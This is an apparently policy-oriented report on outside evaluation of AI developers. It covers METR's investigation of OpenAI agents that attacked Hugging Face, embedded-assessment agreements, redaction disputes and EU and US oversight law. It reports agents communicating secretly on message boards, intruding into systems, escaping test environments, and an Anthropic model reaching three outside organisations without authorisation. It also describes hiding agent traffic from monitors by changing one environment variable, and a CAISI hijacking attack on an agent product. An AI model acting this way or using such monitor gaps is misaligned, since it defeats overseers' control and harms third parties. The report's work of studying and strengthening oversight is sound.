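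The agreed period was also narrow, running from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. That period excluded the message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On the day METR published its 91-page report, OpenAI released a 37-page report that covers events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of about one week and must rely on OpenAI for the rest.

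OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained. METR says the report notes any omission that is important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. That admission is to METR's credit, and it is relevant to judging the report's tone.

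### What limited evaluators most?

Evaluators' most concrete complaint about testing before release is that they get too little time. METR thought that more effort would have raised the scores of o3 and o4-mini, and a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left little time to follow up on anything odd. Companies could give evaluators more time without disclosing more of a model's internals, but they would have to release the model later or provide an earlier, less finished version for testing.

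METR attributed most of the stated limitations of its investigation at OpenAI to the amount of material. With more staff or more days, people could have checked more of what the AI analysts wrote. Charnock, Williams and colleagues put more weight on access, noting that the investigators could neither query the main model nor search the infrastructure data directly. Both explanations are right, but they apply to different questions. Extra staff would have made the account of that week more reliable. But the investigators would still have needed the model to test whether the agents would do worse things in another setting, and the training records to learn how training produced the behaviour.

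The late involvement of outsiders may have mattered even more. The agents' secret communication began in May, and no outside investigator arrived until the end of July. METR's pilot at Anthropic had shown in March that one outsider could find unknown problems in a company's monitoring. A similar test at OpenAI might have found some before the attack, though nobody knows whether an embedded evaluator would have noticed what OpenAI's staff missed for weeks. By the time of the incident, METR had concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough by itself to manage risk. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

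Evaluators said much less in these reports about missing activations or gradients. This is some evidence that time, records and early involvement are more urgent needs, but it is limited because METR mostly studies what models do and write, and an evaluator who has never had a model's activations cannot easily say what they would have revealed. After the Hugging Face incident, activations might have helped to show whether the agents' written reasoning accurately reflected their motives. The investigators could not find out because they had no access to the main model.

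## Evaluators inside the company and control of their findings

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their companies. By mid-November both companies had agreements in place. Each agreement covers what the evaluators may examine and, separately, what they may disclose to others, so evaluators can have broad access but little freedom to report what they find.

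### The case for working on site

Charnock, Williams and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They compare this access with that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Evaluators who work on site but can see only a few files would not meet this standard.

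Whether an AI agent inside a company can do damage depends on its permissions, the monitors that watch it, and how staff respond to alerts. A developer could build a replica of these systems for outsiders to test, but nobody outside could confirm that the replica was accurate, and it would soon be out of date. For example, METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could hide its traffic from the monitors entirely by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts). METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

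Evaluators on site can also compare sources. A policy may require staff to review every alert within an hour, the logs may show that some alerts waited for days, and the engineer on duty may know why. An evaluator with only one of the three could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that working on site can give evaluators deeper access with tighter security. Remote evaluators usually need a login that works over the internet, and anyone who steals it gets the same access they had. On site, the developer can require evaluators to use its laptops in a locked room, log what they open, and stop them from taking copies.

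METR's own experience supports this. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had opened an unreleased, helpful-only model.

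Evaluators who work in the company's office overhear conversations and see things outside their assignment, so on-site work increases what they know while making theft by strangers less likely. This tradeoff is good for weights and activations, which nobody can memorize, but worse for training methods, which an evaluator may remember without trying to.

### Objections and precedents

Charnock and colleagues respond to the worry about trade secrets by describing how other industries give inspectors access to valuable information. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable office with read-only access to a bank's systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit only agreed "strategic points" in a nuclear facility. The inspected state may send someone to accompany them and must consent to each inspector's appointment. In the United States, certain senior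 bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

A developer could adopt all of these rules and also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, a restriction its own engineers often don't face. The American bank rule is a loose precedent, and the locked office and the escort are closer ones. The bank rule discourages examiners from going easy on a future employer, whereas AI developers mostly fear that an evaluator will take knowledge to someone else.

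An evaluator's records could also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to produce a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence against itself that a competitor avoids by keeping them out. Evaluators can promise to tell the developer about any legal demand and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will still bear much of the risk, because an assessment meant to provide assurance may uncover wrongdoing instead.

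They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop evaluators from publishing their findings. The public would then learn only the purpose and dates of the visit. The clause would make developers more willing to take part, but if they used it only after bad results, every published assessment would be favourable.

Cost is a weak reason for a developer to refuse to host evaluators, who need roughly the same vetting, laptops and desks as any new employee. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic at about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and the regulator of national banks keeps a permanent presence at banks with assets above $500 billion. Evaluators bear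 a heavier burden than developers, because few organisations can do this work and staff who spend a year at one company can't test another's models during that time.

These precedents support inspection in general better than they support inspection by invitation. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes them can't cancel the visit. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is correct, and a contract between the two can't fully solve the problem. But an evaluator without authority can still publish, and Anthropic would have to explain itself if it ended METR's access after promising it.

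### The autumn agreements

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the six can use internal tools on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

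A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Besides Apollo Research and METR, they are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

The table compares the terms the companies and evaluators have described publicly. An agreement may cover a subject even if the cell for it is blank.

| Agreement | Duration | Systems seen | Who grants further access | Payment | Redaction right | Escalation |
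|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's risk team | | None, but free model use | Certain sensitive information | |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems | | | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
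| METR at OpenAI | | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | | None | | OpenAI's dispute procedure |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | A contact at OpenAI, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
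| Goodfire at OpenAI | | Model internals, with a focus on training runs | | | | OpenAI's dispute procedure |

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded the question of how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Its planned work at OpenAI could fill that gap. OpenAI chooses the training run, but according to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR would choose its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

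Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Few outsiders have been able to check a developer's tests in this way. Transluce's staff will also have access to at least one internal-only model, but their agreement with OpenAI bars them from publishing any results about it. Transluce disclosed this serious restriction in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in one, it could not include the finding in its public report.

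The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, whose members outrank the staff Transluce is assessing. The usefulness of this access depends on whether the committee acts, and the public may have no way of knowing whether it does.

### Is this employee-level access?

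Transluce answers for itself. It wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", which is what Altman had promised.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can interview staff, but it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

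OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked four good partners and deserves credit for hosting the work voluntarily. He also thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge, and points out that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, without mentioning the pledge.

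OpenAI can fairly claim to give assessors unusually deep access, because outsiders have rarely seen checkpoints, training data and monitoring records together. But the assessors cannot explore freely. An assessor limited to the documents and people OpenAI has approved can find only the problems those sources reveal, while an employee might notice an odd remark in a discussion of something else and follow it up.

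A developer could reasonably object to opening all of Slack to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that messaging channels mix safety material with personal information and business strategy, and warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere if they know evaluators are reading. The developer could instead open the channels that deal with monitoring, incidents and training problems, and let evaluators request searches of the rest.

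### What employees say, and what evaluators may repeat

Apollo Research cannot publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and report it if it found one. If the logs were unclear, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

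The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over the most informal evidence, which is often where problems first show up. Readers can learn something from a refusal only if refusals are rare. If OpenAI had a policy of not attesting to whole categories of information, readers couldn't tell from another refusal whether the engineer was right.

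Employees have more to lose than evaluators when the rules about what they may tell evaluators are unclear. OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. A developer is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and evaluators cannot expect staff to ignore it. But an evaluator who hears only from people management has approved will miss what management does not know or does not want to discuss. Which consideration should prevail depends on what the employees shared, what permission they had, and whether they had first tried another route. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessment agreements should explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights. An agreement could also tell staff plainly what they may discuss with evaluators without asking anyone.

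### METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic

The first big test of these arrangements came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

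METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's measure of capabilities. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

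When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The figure of 1.9 measures the pace of improvement from all causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounted for exactly 80%, it contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It also found no bottleneck holding progress back.

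METR published a companion document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The companion review depended on METR's access to two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that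 one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

This is one of the best arguments for embedded assessment so far. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic's best guess was below 2, but it left out how close the guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both versions could have told the public about the difference.

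### What the redactions removed

Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

Some of METR's conclusions are easier to check than others. Readers can examine the estimate of overall pace, at least in part, because METR published the index results and the range of alternative analyses. They have little information for judging the 80% figure. The finding about bottlenecks is even harder to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Yet the bottleneck finding may matter most for the future,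 since it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty in describing the evidence, and no other expert can look at the same material and argue for a different reading.

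Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. An account of how one company doubled its pace would help others do the same, which could be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But the reason applies only to readers who build AI models or might pass the evidence to someone who does. It doesn't explain why a second evaluator, or an official who can keep secrets, should not see everything METR saw.

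### Were the redaction terms narrow?

In September, Amodei proposed that a developer should be able to redact information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but should not be able to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The October agreement with METR likewise lets Anthropic require redactions of certain sensitive material.

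The terms for the November report were broader and let Anthropic redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The terms may have been broader because METR had begun work in August, before Amodei's proposal and the October announcement.

Narrower terms might have made little difference to the published report. In its October announcement, Anthropic cited information about computing power and training as an example of commercially sensitive material. METR's evidence included measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power each used. Most of that evidence would probably have qualified for redaction under either set of terms.

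"Commercially sensitive" is therefore a narrow category only if someone other than the developer can reject the developer's claim that evidence belongs in it. Transluce can at least take a dispute about redactions to the Safety and Security Committee. Details of a training method lose value as competitors catch up, so an agreement could also require the developer to justify each redaction again after a year.

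### The right to describe a redaction

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights with OpenAI. It calls them "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to its pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

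If evaluators lack these rights, readers can't distinguish a thin investigation from a thorough one whose evidence the developer has removed. These rights also discourage excessive redaction, because a company that deletes the basis for a finding knows that the evaluator will say so. METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report offered less protection, since it omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

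The right has limits. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. An honest description can then be so vague that readers learn only that something important is missing.

Transluce will document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. If evaluators all report their conditions in the same form, readers can compare agreements and spot omissions more easily. The Forum also endorsed embedded assessments in a September 2026 letter and set out minimum conditions for their credibility. Citing the Forum, Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the result.

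Transluce's pilot meets the condition on payment. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but the ban on reporting results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the word "full".

### Who is independent?

METR accepts no payment from developers and is funded by donations. It does get free access to their models, which Chan and Huamani report it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could withdraw this benefit, but it is much smaller than a fee that pays salaries.

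Personal ties may be a bigger problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people have the right expertise. METR could still assign staff who have close friends at one company to evaluate another, and ask colleagues who never work on site to review the findings.

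Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One of the evaluators it announced was Accenture, a consulting firm. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. But it earns money by persuading clients to use Claude, and a damaging report about Anthropic could make that harder. The partnership looks like the kind of significant commercial tie that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid.

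Goodfire's findings, by contrast, will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that sells interpretability tools still has good reason to keep a possible customer happy. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is better treated as expert help for OpenAI than as a check on OpenAI's claims.

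Apollo Research, too, offers a commercial product, a monitoring tool called Watcher. If an evaluator recommends better monitoring, readers should know whether it sells monitoring tools. A sensible rule would bar it from selling them to a company whose monitors it is assessing.

### Should readers believe a conclusion without the evidence?

People often accept such conclusions from doctors and financial auditors. Whether they should accept the evaluator's depends on how often the evaluator would reach the same conclusion if it were false.

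Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled. METR then announces that it has, without showing most of its evidence. If METR would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to about 77%:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

If METR would also reach it 40% of the time when it is false, because of poor judgement or some interest in the answer, the estimate should rise only to about 46%:

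(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

METR's record suggests that the lower error rate is closer to the truth. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this, and that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November it said Anthropic had understated its acceleration. An evaluator anxious to please its host would have kept quiet both times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

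There are also reasons for caution in treating the report as an admission that Anthropic would rather have suppressed. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have been glad to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's staff study catastrophic risks from AI, so they may find an alarming answer more natural than a dull one. Neither point shows that METR was wrong.

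Readers would have much better reason to believe the findings if a second group, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, saw the full evidence and published its own conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the unredacted report. As Anthropic releases models that were internal in October, outsiders can also partly check the findings by testing whether those models' scores fit METR's curve.

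For now, readers have good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but weaker reason to believe any exact figure or to assume that nothing will slow it. Reassuring conclusions deserve a stricter standard, because the developer benefits from them and a mistake could do far more harm. METR's agreement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk is one such conclusion, and it is easier to accept because METR said on the same day that the company's public account had been too low.

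## What the law requires and what governments are told

A company can ask an evaluator it invited in to leave, but it can't turn away a regulator that has a legal right to its documents. European and American rules now determine what information about frontier models goes to the public, to officials who must keep it confidential and, in some cases, to outside auditors.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get in confidence | What outside evaluators or auditors get | Binding? |
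|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation and access to the model, on request | Access on the Commission's behalf, if it appoints them | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed | Full versions of both | "Appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days | No, but signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act |
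| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing required | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Incident reports | Nothing required | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted | In stages, from January 2027 and January 2028 |
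| US order of June 2026 | Nothing | Certain models, up to 30 days before other partners | Nothing | No |
| White House Accord | A roadmap for safety controls | Nothing specified | An audit of safety controls, on unspecified terms | No |

### Europe's documents and powers

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested each model. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for such risks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

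The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, but can publish much shorter versions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one of these public summaries, and also the framework that California requires. It sets out three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. A model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks, for example, if it gives small organisations a substantial boost by removing existing bottlenecks. The tier descriptions include no test scores, so readers can't tell which result would move a model to the next tier.

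The Code also asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but doesn't define the term, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are one attempt to define it. The Code is more specific about time, with at least 20 business days as the norm for most evaluations. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

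Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses could face a fine.

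### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these Commission powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews.

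Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A regulator can ask about this without the company's agreement, but METR could not examine it at OpenAI because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the quality of the company's safeguards.

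OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still assessing the replies, according to a Commission spokesperson. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

The companies have a plausible legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. In OpenAI's case, most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which supports the lawyers' argument. The rest ran on a public model, so the exemption is less likely to cover them.

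If the lawyers are right, the Commission's strongest powers may not reach a company's most advanced models until it decides to sell them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using models internally. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did.

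Large developers must give officials two kinds of information that the public does not receive. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The final law omits two provisions that appeared in earlier versions of the bill. One would have made the assessments of internal use public, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The other would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

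The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury." A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering this part of the law if no one was hurt. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report the same theft, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify under California's law. It killed nobody and did not cause the $1 billion in damage that would make it a catastrophe. It might still be reportable because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of that definition. The public can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports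 are exempt from the state's public records law.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, but the data must be anonymized and aggregated. The summary will probably reveal little while only a handful of companies are reporting.

Companies already produced public documents before SB 53, but the law adds a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

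New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### What an Illinois auditor will see

Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year begin later, on 1 January 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

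The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, and the law doesn't mention access to activations or the right to run tests. But the section requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so the audit covers their conduct as well as their documents. The section also contains Illinois's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a company's public and private accounts,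 as METR did when it found that Anthropic had understated its acceleration.

The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state receives the redacted copy too. A private auditor whom the company has chosen and paid will therefore see more than the officials who enforce the law, unless those officials obtain the rest another way. The law's audit provisions give the auditor no right to contest a redaction. A better rule would send the full report to the attorney general, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

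In 2026 California passed one law to develop standards for AI auditors and another to register them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California will bar unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. Registration could keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also exclude small research groups if it is slow or expensive.

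Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. California's maximum is $1 million. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual sales would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. The American fines alone are too small to deter a large developer, though a public finding that it misled people about catastrophic risk might do more damage.

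### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that the companies promised:

- controls on what models can do and how they behave during training and use
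- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is supposed to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

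A company could meet every December deadline without any outsider having examined a model. The Accord does not specify what the auditors may see or whether they may publish it. Their reports go to the board, which is useful if directors are willing to challenge management but gives the public nothing to check. The Accord will matter more if Congress or a state later writes its four layers into law, a possibility the text mentions.

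### What government testers receive

Governments have obtained some of their deepest access to AI models through voluntary agreements. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's models under such agreements.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave the British institute to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers had helpful-only models, unreleased versions of the safeguards and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. They could read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off some safeguards so the institute could test others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

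The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its product, enforcement and classifiers in response, and the institute then attacked the new version. By OpenAI's account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is a much better use of access than a single test in the week before release, because the testers could check whether the fixes worked.

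CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two security flaws that at first seemed impossible to exploit, then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

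The public learns much less than the institutes do. OpenAI published the number of reports and the general types of repair, but not the attacks on its biological safeguards. Publishing those might have helped someone build new attacks. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Officials have more freedom with open-weight models. For its 2025 evaluation, CAISI could download DeepSeek's models, test them and publish the results without the company's permission.

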